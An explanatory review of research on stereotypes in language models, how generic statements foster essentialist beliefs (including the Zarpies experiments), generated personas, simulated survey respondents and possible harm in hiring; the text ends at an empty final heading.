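# Stereotypes in language models, essentialist beliefs about social groups, and harm in hiring

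## Stereotypes, essentialist beliefs and what language models learn

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict text from very large amounts of human writing. Most of the models people use have had further training to answer questions and follow instructions. Some employers now use these models to screen job applicants. The writing that models learn from contains stereotypes about women, men, races, religions and classes, and those stereotypes reappear in what the models write and in how they rank people.

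Researchers worry about stereotypes in language models for two reasons. People who read stereotyped text from a model may come to hold an essentialist belief about a group, the belief that it has a fixed inner nature that makes its members alike and explains what they do. A model used in hiring may also rank a qualified applicant lower because of a stereotype, even if nobody's beliefs change.

### Nurses, women and nature

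A stereotype is a generalised expectation about what the members of a social group are like, what they want or what they are good at. It can be flattering, and it can be roughly right on average. Some research on models uses a narrower definition. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which tests the models that developers use to score other models' answers, counts only traits tied to a group "in ways that reinforce existing social hierarchies". The wider definition is more useful for hiring, because a flattering stereotype can also keep someone from getting a job. For example, a manager who thinks of women as caring may offer a woman care work and promote someone else.

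In English text, the word "nurse" appears with "she" much more often than "carpenter" does. This is a statistical association between words, and it would hold even if no reader had any opinion about women. "Women are caring" is a stereotype, because it creates an expectation about the next woman one meets. "Women are caring by nature" adds an essentialist explanation. Someone can accept the stereotype and reject this explanation, perhaps because they think that girls get dolls and praise for looking after their brothers, or that hospitals hired women when other employers would not. These are structural explanations, which trace a group's traits to its circumstances.

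Psychologists who study essentialism therefore focus less on which traits people assign to a group than on where people think those traits come from. *When the Minority Thinks “Essentially” Like the Majority* gives the example of someone saying, about a competitive man, that men are "just made that way".

### The parts of an essentialist belief

In *Childhood Essentialism*, the psychologist Susan Gelman defines essentialism as the intuitive belief that certain categories have an underlying reality beneath surface appearances. She is describing a bias in how people think, not claiming that social groups have essences. People can hold this belief without knowing what the essence is.

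Nobody has settled on a list of components. Gelman sets out five lists by different psychologists, the shortest with four entries and the longest with eleven. Most of the overlap comes down to four ideas:

- **Sharp and natural boundaries.** Nature draws the line between groups, and everyone falls on one side of it. Gelman cites a survey in which most Americans agreed that two people of the same race are always genetically closer than two people of different races, which is false.
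- **Fixed membership.** Nothing that happens to a person moves them out of the category. Researchers test for this in young children with a porcupine that someone has made to look like a cactus. The essentialist answer is that it is still a porcupine.
- **Uniform members.** Under the surface the members are all alike, so that knowing one tells you a good deal about the rest.
- **An inner cause.** The group's typical traits come from inside. Four-year-olds who hear that a newborn baby is a girl expect her to like dolls later on, whatever her upbringing.

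People can hold some of these beliefs without the others. They essentialise adolescents, even though everyone eventually leaves that category. Children aged six to eight who learn that a trait is inborn do not conclude that it cannot change. In the experiments reported in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, children could treat an invented group as a real kind of person while attributing its traits to upbringing.

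Text from a language model that makes all nurses, or all Nigerians, sound the same conveys only one component of essentialist belief. A reader could accept the sameness and still explain it by schooling or poverty. *Verbally Highlighting Extrinsic Causes of Novel Social Disparities* warns that such structural explanations can themselves support stereotyping and judgements that a group's members are alike. To show that a model's output produces essentialist belief, an experiment has to measure beliefs about causes and permanence as well as traits.

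### How a model picks up an association

Training begins with a model whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are more or less random. The training program gives the model a stretch of real text, such as "The nurse took off", with the next word hidden. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary (strictly, to fragments of words). If the real next word is "her", the program adjusts the parameters slightly so that "her" would have received a higher probability. It repeats this across trillions of words. The procedure does not distinguish between grammar, fact and prejudice. If "her" follows more often than "his" in sentences about nurses, a model that gives "her" a higher probability predicts better, so training adjusts the parameters in that direction.

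Outsiders cannot compare the output of most commercial models with their training text, but they can do so for the OLMo models, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text it trained them on. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 100,000 documents from that text for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words, and "homemaker" had the highest share, at 84.8%. The researchers then had the first OLMo model continue neutral openings about a typical day in each job. The model copied the imbalance and exaggerated it. On a scale where 0 means an even split between the sexes, the average imbalance was 0.25 in the training text and 0.35 in the model's output.

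Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, worked out when this learning happens. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, or snapshots saved during training, on pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and its counterpart with "diligent". A model leans towards stereotypes if it prefers the stereotyped version in more than half of the pairs. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this leaning grew fastest in about the first 7% of pre-training, around when the model acquired basic language skills, and then mostly levelled off.

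They also checked whether the leaning follows the training text. Their measure was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

A positive value means the words tend to appear together. For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the value for the opposite wording from the value for the stereotyped wording. The larger this difference was in the training text, the more strongly the model tended to prefer the stereotype. This link was absent at the start of training and statistically reliable from step 2,000 onwards.

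This is a correlation, and the paper presents its explanation, that stereotypes and fluent language come from the same word statistics, as a conjecture, though it fits how the models are trained. It does not supply an easy remedy. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures of text, leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

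### What post-training changes

Post-training is the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example answers, then usually on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and often finish with tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers do much of their work to stop models from endorsing stereotypes at this stage.

Post-training changes what models write. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted four versions of OLMo 3 to write short stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the worker's gender. One version was from before post-training, and the other three were from its successive stages. The odds that the model wrote about a woman rose with each stage, reaching 2.31 times their original level after the first, 2.77 times after the second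 and 3.14 times after the third. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, the models wrote about women more often than American employment figures would suggest.

The order of the jobs, however, stayed the same. Across all four versions, the odds that a nurse was a woman were 7.4 times the odds for an artist, and the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of the artist's. Post-training had raised the number of women in nearly every job, but carpenters were still mostly men. Thaler and colleagues found much the same pattern in the tuned versions of the earlier OLMo. It is unclear why the number of women rose. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the example answers for OLMo 3, and most mentions of the 15 occupations in those answers leaned male. The prompts could explain part of the rise, since in both studies the untuned model continued an unfinished text while the tuned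 ones followed an instruction or answered a question.

Yahia and colleagues examined the models' internal states, which gets around some of that difficulty. They scrambled the word that named the group to disrupt the cue for the stereotype, then restored the model's internal state at one point at a time to see where the preference came back. It came back at nearly the same points before and after post-training. Copying internal states from the untuned model into the tuned one, or the reverse, restored the preference about as well as using a model's own states. This is fairly direct evidence that the association remains after post-training. However, the models in this part of the study had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

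*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that after post-training, Meta's Llama 3 70B agreed with only 8% of statements linking "black" to weapons, guilt or bad traits, down from 50%. Indirect word tasks still brought out the link, which makes it an implicit association. This result is what one would expect from training that scores answers, because a model can earn a good score by declining to endorse a stereotype without losing the association.

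Models may also refuse degrading stereotypes more often than flattering ones. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, asked seven models to fill a blank with the name of a group. For caste, the models refused 8.7% of the prompts with a degrading description and 1.0% of those with a flattering one; for race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, an AI-security company, and a prompt that offers only group names pushes a model towards stereotyping. But the difference matters for essentialism because essentialist claims are often flattering. The paper's example of a benevolent stereotype, "Women are naturally nurturing", offends few people but still assumes that women share an inner nature.

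### Essentialist wording without a believer

If a language model writes that women are nurturing by nature, the harm to a reader does not depend on whether the model believes it. Gelman reports that widely used biology textbooks present sex differences as discrete, although they vary continuously and overlap. Pupils can pick up the mistaken idea from a textbook even though a textbook has no beliefs. A language model trained on such text can produce similar statements.

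A sentence can also convey an essentialist idea without mentioning nature. Gelman notes that parents rarely state such ideas outright to their children. Instead, they convey them through category labels and generic statements, which are claims about a whole group with no "some", "most" or "all", such as "women multitask". She adds that this language teaches children which groups to essentialize, but does not create the tendency to do so. If the same is true of adults who read a chatbot's answers, a model would influence them mainly through which groups it singles out.

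### Two kinds of harm and two routes to them

Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, as in a story where every nurse is a woman. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) include demeaning a group, denying it recognition, stereotyping it, and treating it as fixed. The last of these is close to essentialism. Allocative harm comes from withholding a job, money or some other opportunity, as when a screening tool marks down male applicants for nursing posts.

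Accuracy is a weaker defence than it looks against either charge. Kim and colleagues point out that even an accurate stereotype can do harm, because constant repetition reinforces the existing hierarchy. In hiring, an accurate group average can also be a poor guide to individual applicants. Suppose that one group averages 52 on a skills test and another averages 50, and that scores in both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The difference is real, but if an employer draws one person at random from each group, the person from the lower-scoring group will do better about 44 times in 100. An employer who chooses by group will therefore be wrong nearly half the time, and has no need to choose that way when the applicants' own scores are available. The averages also don't show what caused the gap, which would look the same whether it came from biology or from bad schools.

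A model's associations could lead to such harms in two ways. In the first, the model writes something stereotyped, which changes a reader's beliefs about the group, and the reader later treats a member of that group differently. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. Readers may ignore the text, or adopt the stereotype without believing that it reflects the group's inner nature. Even if their essentialist beliefs do grow stronger, the effect on behaviour can vary. *A neurocognitive approach to studying processes underlying parents’ gender socialization* reports that people who see gender differences as innate are often readier to endorse gender inequalities. But Gelman also describes research in which essentialist beliefs reduced prejudice, for example over body weight and same-sex attraction, possibly because people stop blaming others for traits they consider inborn.

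In the other route, an employer has a model score job applications, and the model's association between a name and a kind of job affects the score. This can happen without anyone reading a stereotyped sentence, and without the recruiter or the applicant holding essentialist beliefs. The applicant may never use the model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such people indirect stakeholders and gives the example of a patient whose doctor uses a model to take notes.

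The two routes call for different experiments. To test the route through readers, researchers must compare the beliefs of people who have read a model's text with those of people who have read something else. Testing the direct route requires only applications that are identical except for signs of the applicant's identity, so it needs no human subjects. Real hiring can involve both routes. A recruiter who reads a model's summary of a candidate before deciding may pass on the model's association or act on a belief that the summary has just strengthened, and a rejection alone doesn't show which happened.

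## Experiments with invented groups: how general statements create essentialist beliefs

People already have beliefs about women and Nigerians, so it is hard to tell how one more sentence about them affects a reader. Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing a group. They describe it differently to two sets of people, then compare what each set believes. Most of this research concerns generic statements, the claims about whole groups that Gelman thinks teach children which groups to essentialise.

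### The Zarpies

Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek ran the best-known experiments of this kind, in *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism* (2012). They showed four-year-olds and adults pictures of an invented people, the Zarpies. Each picture showed one Zarpie with an unusual habit or trait. The Zarpies varied in race, age and sex, so participants couldn't take "Zarpie" to mean a race, and nothing in the pictures suggested that Zarpies shared a biology.

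All participants saw the same Zarpies with the same habits, and only the wording differed. Some heard generics, such as "Zarpies love to eat flowers". Others heard "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers", which names the group but makes a claim about one individual. A third set heard "This one loves to eat flowers", which doesn't name the group.

The researchers measured essentialist belief with several kinds of question about things the pictures had not covered. One was whether a baby born to a Zarpie but raised by other people would grow up with the Zarpies' habits or with those of the people who raised it. The researchers combined the answers into a single score. Children and adults who had heard generics scored higher than those who had heard the other wordings. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, a 2025 review by Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, adds that such effects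 last for at least several days and begin to appear between two and a half and three years of age.

The participants heard the generic statement that Zarpies eat flowers, and inferred for themselves that Zarpies are born that way.

The third study in the 2012 paper tested whether essentialist beliefs make people use more generics. The researchers led some parents, but not others, to hold essentialist beliefs about the Zarpies, then had the parents talk about the group with their children. Parents who essentialised the Zarpies used more generics. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025) reports similar results from studies of adults' writing, in which people refer to a group in general terms more often when they see it as a unified whole. If the people who wrote a model's training text behave this way, the text will contain the most generics about the groups they essentialise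 most.

### Which parts of the belief change

A single score may not show which components of essentialism changed. Leshin, Leslie and Rhodes measured the components separately in *Does It Matter How We Speak About Social Kinds?* (2021), an online experiment with 204 children aged four and a half to eight. A 16-page picture book introduced one Zarpie per page, with either a generic statement ("Zarpies are scared of ladybugs") or a statement about that Zarpie alone. The children then answered questions about why a Zarpie behaves as it does, whether it could behave differently, whether a baby would inherit the behaviour and whether other Zarpies would share it.

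Children who had heard generics were more likely to think that the Zarpies' traits came from inside them, and that a Zarpie could not be otherwise. The effects Leshin and colleagues report do not extend to inheritance, or to generalising from one Zarpie to the rest. A child can think that something inside a Zarpie makes it fear ladybugs without having a view on whether it got the fear from its parents. This result is narrower than the 2012 score suggests, but belief in an inner cause is close to the core of essentialism.

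### Why exceptions do so little damage

Beukeboom points out that one boy who never touches a truck refutes "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". Generic statements like the second one tolerate exceptions in a way that no simple rule about numbers can explain. Rothermund and Deutsch (2025) give the standard puzzle in *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*. People accept "Birds lay eggs", although only healthy adult females do, and reject "Birds are female", although female birds must outnumber egg-laying ones. They also accept "Mosquitoes carry diseases", although only a small minority of mosquitoes do.

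Part of the answer is that people also care whether a trait sets the group apart. Ryu and colleagues measured this in 2022 with generics that people had rated, and Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, reproduced their equation from the published ratings. For sentences that give a category some feature, it is

$$A=-1.81+0.04P+1.16C-0.01(P\times C)$$

where $A$ is how acceptable people find the generic, from −3 to +3, and $P$ is how likely they think a member is to have the trait, from 0 to 100. $C$ is cue validity, also from −3 to +3, which is how likely something with the trait is to belong to this category and not to a similar one. Collecting the terms in $C$ shows that one extra point of cue validity adds $1.16-0.01P$ to acceptability. That is about 1.06 points for a trait that 10% of members have, and only about 0.26 for a trait that 90% have. A rare trait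 can therefore support a generic if it is distinctive enough.

The equation accounts for only 55% of the variance in people's ratings, but it helps to explain why counterexamples are weak. Somebody who believes that lawyers are greedy and then meets a generous one has a reason to lower $P$ slightly, but no reason to change $C$, which depends on whether greedy people tend to be lawyers. Noticing some greedy dentists would give them a reason to lower $C$.

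People accept generics on thin evidence but then interpret them as strong claims. Undergraduates in earlier experiments took generics to cover almost all members of a category, and people will even agree that "All ducks lay eggs". According to *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024), this tendency is worse for striking traits, where people reason from "some" to "most" and even to "all". A writer who knows of a few cases can therefore state a generic in good faith and leave the reader believing something much stronger.

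Researchers still disagree about what makes a generic seem justified. In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) showed people how a trait was distributed across two invented groups and asked them to judge a generic about it. According to Abassy and colleagues, people compared how common the trait was in the two groups, and they accepted the generic more readily for a dangerous trait only when the trait was neither rare nor very common.

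Rothermund and Deutsch think that when people learn about a group, memory stores a link between the group and a trait, which can be strong or weak but carries no percentage. People do tend to misremember sentences with "some" or "most" as generics more often than the reverse. In three experiments, participants learned about one invented kind and then another, such as the Aquarids and the Neptunians, sea creatures with human faces and tentacles. Participants were more willing to accept a generic about a trait that only one kind had, but only if they had learned about that kind second. In real life, Rothermund and Deutsch note, the group that people learn about second is typically a minority or an out-group. If the result carries over, people will accept a generic about a distinctive trait more readily when the group that has it is a minority than when it is the majority.

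### Generics and percentages in people's judgements

Somebody can agree that lawyers are greedy while thinking that most individual lawyers are not. Psychologists usually define stereotypes as beliefs about groups, but Hammond (2017) explains in *The Cognitive Structure of Social Stereotypes* that this definition does not specify which of these two beliefs is the stereotype. In *Investigating the cognitive structure of stereotypes*, Matthew Hammond and Andrei Cimpian compared generic beliefs, such as that men are strong, with statistical beliefs about how many men are strong. The generic beliefs predicted people's social judgements better.

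People may endorse "Lawyers are greedy" because they already judge lawyers harshly, so the finding does not show which came first. Still, it casts doubt on using statistics to correct stereotypes. If a chatbot told a reader what share of lawyers are greedy, the reader might correct their estimate but keep the generic belief, which better predicts how they will treat the next lawyer.

### Cultural traits and real groups

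In a 2019 study, Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil found that adults thought an invented group had an essence when generics described its biological traits, and thought it was a social creation when they described cultural ones. They then tested this with 240 American children aged four to nine, in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*. Each child heard 16 generics about the "Vawnsies". In one condition, the generics described bodies, as in "Vawnsies have freckles on their feet", and in the other they described customs and beliefs, such as thinking that stones can come alive.

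The generics persuaded children in both conditions that being a Vawnsie explained the traits. When asked questions such as whether a person had freckled feet "because he's a Vawnsie", children agreed 87% of the time. Their beliefs about inheritance depended on the type of trait. When a Vawnsie's baby grew up with an American mother, children expected it to have the Vawnsie traits 65% of the time if the traits were biological and 27% if they were cultural, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. The four- and five-year-olds did not distinguish between the two kinds of trait, but tended to attribute both to upbringing.

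Rhodes and colleagues agree that adults regard traits as innate after a run of biological generics but not after a run of social ones. But they object to drawing a negative conclusion from one component of essentialism. The objection has some force here, because Noyes and Keil measured inheritance, while Leshin and colleagues found their effects on other components. Rhodes and colleagues also cite an experiment that used generics with an outside cause, in which Zarpies have striped hair because they "are taught to paint stripes in their hair". Children who heard these generics still essentialised Zarpies more than children who heard the same explanation about a single Zarpie.

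How a chatbot's answers affect adult readers depends largely on the trait. Freckled feet are plainly biological and a belief about stones is plainly cultural, but the traits in workplace stereotypes, such as being caring, ambitious or good with numbers, could be either. Rhodes and colleagues say that adults can understand a generic as describing outside causes when someone makes those causes obvious, but that this is often not their first guess. Separate experiments address whether spelling out the causes is a reliable remedy.

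The other doubt is that Zarpies are invented, so a participant who hears 16 generics about them in a few minutes has almost nothing else to go on. An adult who reads that women multitask knows women personally and has already come across thousands of sentences about them. One more generic might change very little, either because the reader knows better or already essentialises women. Noyes and Keil themselves warn that gender may be special, since children across cultures assume that it is natural.

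Evidence on real groups comes mainly from recordings of parents talking to their children. Children essentialise gender more when their parents use proportionally more generics about gender, even when researchers count only generics that go against the stereotype, such as "Girls play football". In the United States, children showed more racial bias when their parents made more generic references to race, although most of these references were about racism, as in "Black people face discrimination". These are correlations, and the 2012 experiment showed that essentialist beliefs make parents use generics, so the generics could be only a symptom of a belief that parents pass on in some other way. But the findings on football and discrimination are evidence against the view that well-meant content makes a generic harmless, at least for children.

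### How models judge generics

A model could add to the problem by treating generics as broader or more certain than people do. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026, *Public Understanding of Science*) compared how people and models interpret 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared in three forms: as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". On five-point scales, 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions in 50 separate chats each.

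| Ratings of generic conclusions, in points above or below laypeople | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Both models rated the generics as more widely applicable than laypeople did, and laypeople gave them higher ratings than the two groups of experts in the fields the conclusions came from. The gap between the models and laypeople was larger for past-tense conclusions than for generics, by 0.20 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 for DeepSeek. The models therefore seem to treat research conclusions as broad whatever their wording.

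ChatGPT-5 also preferred to write in generics. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a statistically significant finding of medium size, it chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% for human participants. Most participants chose "this study suggests". DeepSeek mostly did the same, so the preference evidently varies between systems. Both models are now more than a year old.

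Most of the conclusions were about treatments, diseases or people in general. A few were about social groups, including one about autistic people's screen use. But a high rating on these scales means only that a claim applies to many people, not that it applies because of their nature.

Abassy and colleagues report more reassuring results on how models judge generics outside science. They had twelve models, some released in 2026, rate sentences for acceptability, prevalence and cue validity. The models weighed prevalence against cue validity much as people do, though less clearly, and like people, most of the larger ones rejected "Canadians are right-handed". Unlike people, the models rated sentences barely more acceptable when the trait was striking or dangerous, although they recognised which traits were striking. Their acceptability ratings depended most on whether they judged the statement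 to be true. This ought to make them less ready than people to accept an alarming generic about a group on the basis of a few cases. However, a model that rejects a generic in a rating task might still write it.

### What models write

The closest thing to a count of generics in model output comes from science summaries. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and found that models often dropped details that limited a conclusion, turning qualified claims into generics. The chatbots were five times as likely as human experts to oversimplify, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, and they overgeneralised about twice as often when asked for accuracy as when asked for a simple summary.

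Nobody appears to have published a count of generics about social groups in language models' writing. This is a serious gap because the Zarpies experiments show how generics can affect a reader, but not how many generics chatbot users encounter. To be useful, a count would also need to be compared with the number in people's answers to the same questions.

Generics are hard to count because, as Rhodes and colleagues explain, English has no special form for them. Only context and meaning show that "A cat is a feline" is generic and "A cat showed up on my doorstep" is not. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) describes features that could help identify generics, such as whether a sentence labels a whole group with a noun, and whether it describes a lasting trait or behaviour in one situation. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, built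 a classifier that picks out bare general claims in training text and agreed with human judges 83% of the time. Researchers could also run it on a model's answers.

Even a good count of generics would miss stories that can illustrate a generic without containing one, such as Beukeboom's example in which "Mr. Sato routinely stayed late in the office".

### Essentialist categories from text alone

If people pass essentialist thinking to one another through language, a system that has learned only from language might show it too. Zhang, She and colleagues (2023), in *You are what you're for*, tested this by giving language models short scenarios from psychologists' studies of essentialism. Some were transformation tasks like the one with the porcupine and the cactus. The models gave more weight to a thing's purpose and material than to its appearance, and when all three varied, purpose counted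 for more than material. The models' answers also matched people's well in studies that varied a thing's purpose. The researchers conclude that language alone may be enough to produce essentialist beliefs.

The result shows that text contains enough information to reproduce a pattern of human answers, but not that children acquire the pattern that way. The models may also have encountered the original studies in their training text. The main tests concerned what a thing is for, made of or looks like, which is not closely related to whether women are caring by nature. A 2024 study by Hu and colleagues, which Abassy and colleagues summarise, found contrary evidence on a distinction close to the core of essentialism. When traits were equally frequent, models largely failed to separate those that follow from being a certain kind of thing from those that are merely common in it.

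Mun and colleagues have since run something like a Zarpies experiment on a model. They first tested existing models, from the Pythia and OLMo 3 families, on 199 pairs of a category and a trait. These included 50 stereotypes about nationalities or the sexes, such as "Japanese" with "hardworking" and "men" with "childish". They counted a model as using its knowledge flexibly if it made the trait more probable when the context supported it and less probable when the context undermined it, such as when aeroplanes have broken engines. Models of every size did worse on pairs for which bare statements of the claim made up more of the training text.

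To test for cause, the researchers then trained a very small model, with 68 million parameters, on children's stories to which they had added two invented categories, the "valins", who are poor, and the "pezzdens", who are fast. Repeating only the general claim made the model less flexible, while a mixture that also included individual cases, exceptions and reasons for the exceptions made it more flexible. This clearly resembles what Leshin and colleagues found in children, who decided after hearing generics that a Zarpie could not be otherwise. However, a shift in word probabilities in so small a model is very different from a belief about what makes a Zarpie a Zarpie.

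## How models portray groups: generated personas and simulated survey respondents

Researchers have studied how models describe individual members of a social group more closely than how often models generalise about the group. Much of this work concerns personas, descriptions of imagined people that designers use to think about who will use a product. Some companies now sell "synthetic users", language models that answer questions as a given kind of person, and social scientists have tried using models as cheap replacements for survey respondents. Anyone who relies on such a persona is drawing conclusions about a group of real people from a description of one fictional member.

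### Finding the words that set a group apart

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 90 personas from each model for each of the 15 combinations of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders.

The title comes from linguistics. English marks a plural noun with an "s" and leaves the singular unmarked. Speakers do something similar when they mention that a lawyer is Black but not that a lawyer is white. Cheng and colleagues therefore treated white people and men as the unmarked groups and looked for words the models used more often to describe everyone else.

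Raw counts would mislead here, because a rare word can easily turn up three times in one set of texts and never in another. The researchers used a method that Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, developed for studying political conflict. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, a later study of personas, write the score for a word $w$ as

$$\delta_w=\frac{\log\dfrac{c_1+p}{N_1-c_1+P-p}-\log\dfrac{c_2+p}{N_2-c_2+P-p}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_1+p}+\dfrac{1}{c_2+p}}}$$

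Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the word's counts in the group's personas and the unmarked group's personas, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the total numbers of words in those two sets. $p$ is the word's count in a larger background text of $P$ words. The top line compares the odds of meeting the word in each set. Adding the background counts to both sides pulls the odds together, which matters most for rare words. The bottom line estimates how much the difference would vary by chance. If the word were equally common in both sets, a score beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

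Suppose that the personas of Black women and of white people each run to 10,000 words, and that "resilience" appears 30 times in the first set and 5 times in the second. Suppose also that it appears 20 times in 40,000 words of background text. Then

$$\delta=\frac{\log\frac{50}{49{,}950}-\log\frac{25}{49{,}975}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{25}}}\approx\frac{0.694}{0.245}\approx 2.83$$

and "resilience" counts as distinctive. A word that appears three times in the first set, never in the second and once in the background scores only 1.24, so it does not. To list a word as distinctive of Black women, Cheng and colleagues required it to pass this test twice, once against the white personas and once against the personas of men.

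### Why "resilient" is a problem

The words that distinguished white personas were mostly plain physical descriptions, such as "blonde", "pale" and "freckles". Distinctive words for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", and those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous". Middle Eastern personas disproportionately mentioned religion. "Heritage" and "culture" were distinctive of several non-white groups, while "strength" and "resilience" appeared especially in personas of Black women. None of the distinctive words was negative, and GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1.

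People also stereotype when they write such descriptions. In an earlier study by Kambhatla and colleagues, Black and white Americans responded to similar prompts. Cheng and colleagues checked both the models' personas and these human responses against lists of common stereotypes about each race. The models used words from the lists at a higher rate than people did, but they kept to flattering ones such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a wider range. The lists are a crude measure, though, since GPT-3.5's white personas contained more words from the Black list than its Black personas did, because GPT-3.5 also described white men as tall and athletic.

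Cheng and colleagues object to the word "resilient" partly because praising people for enduring hardship makes the hardship seem normal. They cite research that links the ideal of the Strong Black Woman to psychological distress and poor health. They also argue that the models reduce members of a group to a small set of seemingly fixed characteristics, which they call essentialism.

However, sameness is only one component of essentialism, and circumstances can easily explain resilience, since people need it when life is hard. Some personas go further. In one by GPT-4, a Black woman describes her hair as a crown "passed down to me from generations of strong Black women". Hair texture is inherited, but the sentence does not separate it from strength of character.

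Reversing a stereotype may not help. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was a distinctive word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these words came from the developer's attempts to reduce bias. If a model mentions independence only when it describes women, a reader may infer that independence is unusual in a woman. The finding about parents who tell their children that girls play football is consistent with this.

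### Stories that resemble one another

*Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) measures how much a model's descriptions of a group vary, which distinctive words don't show. Psychologists had found that people tend to see low-status groups as more uniform than high-status ones, and that members of low-status groups often see their own group that way too. To test whether ChatGPT showed the same tendency, Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 short texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. They used 13 formats, from biographies to horror stories, and generated 500 texts for each prompt.

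They turned each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording. They then compared the embeddings $a$ and $b$ of every two texts from the same prompt by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Five hundred texts make 124,750 pairs.

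Pairs of texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar than pairs about white Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Six other ways of measuring similarity gave the same pattern. These differences are moderate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans will be more alike than a random pair about white Americans about 60 times in 100. The difference between women and men was far smaller (0.037 standard deviations) and was absent among white Americans.

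The two most similar stories about African American men both begin "In a world divided by prejudice" and then describe a man who overcomes it. The obstacle in these stories is other people's behaviour, which is closer to a structural explanation than to an essentialist one. The similarity between the stories can still matter, because people who come to see a group as more varied show less prejudice and discriminate less, according to Lee and colleagues.

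### Speaking about a group and speaking as one of its members

A model simulating a survey respondent may not answer as a member of that respondent's group would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) give a reason in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*: text on the internet rarely states who wrote it. A blind woman who posts a recipe has no reason to mention that she is blind, so a model trained on the recipe learns nothing from it about what blind people write. The words "blind person" appear mostly in text about blind people, much of it written by sighted people. A prompt containing those words is therefore likely to produce answers that reflect what sighted people think blind people are like.

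Wang and colleagues tested this with 3,200 participants, 16 identities covering race, gender, age and disability, and four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models). Members of each group answered questions for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers told the models to "speak from the perspective of" a member. They then used six measures to determine which set of human answers each model's answers resembled more. This gave 24 comparisons per identity for each question.

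When models were asked to describe life in America as a member of a particular group, their answers were reliably closer to outsiders' imitations of that group in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

The highest figure, however, was 23 out of 24, for white people, which doesn't fit the idea that models mainly misrepresent disadvantaged groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people seldom mention their own race, so text that mentions whiteness comes disproportionately from others. This explanation is consistent with their argument, which depends on who mentions a group rather than on the group's status, but they offered it after seeing the results. The effect also disappeared on narrower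 tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. For many identities, members' and outsiders' answers did not differ reliably, so it means little that a model was closer to one than to the other.

The best support for the argument comes from a remedy the researchers tried. Writers' names, unlike their races, often appear beside what they write. When the researchers replaced "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. Llama 2's answers for Black men were an exception, and white-sounding names made less difference.

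### Flattening in numbers

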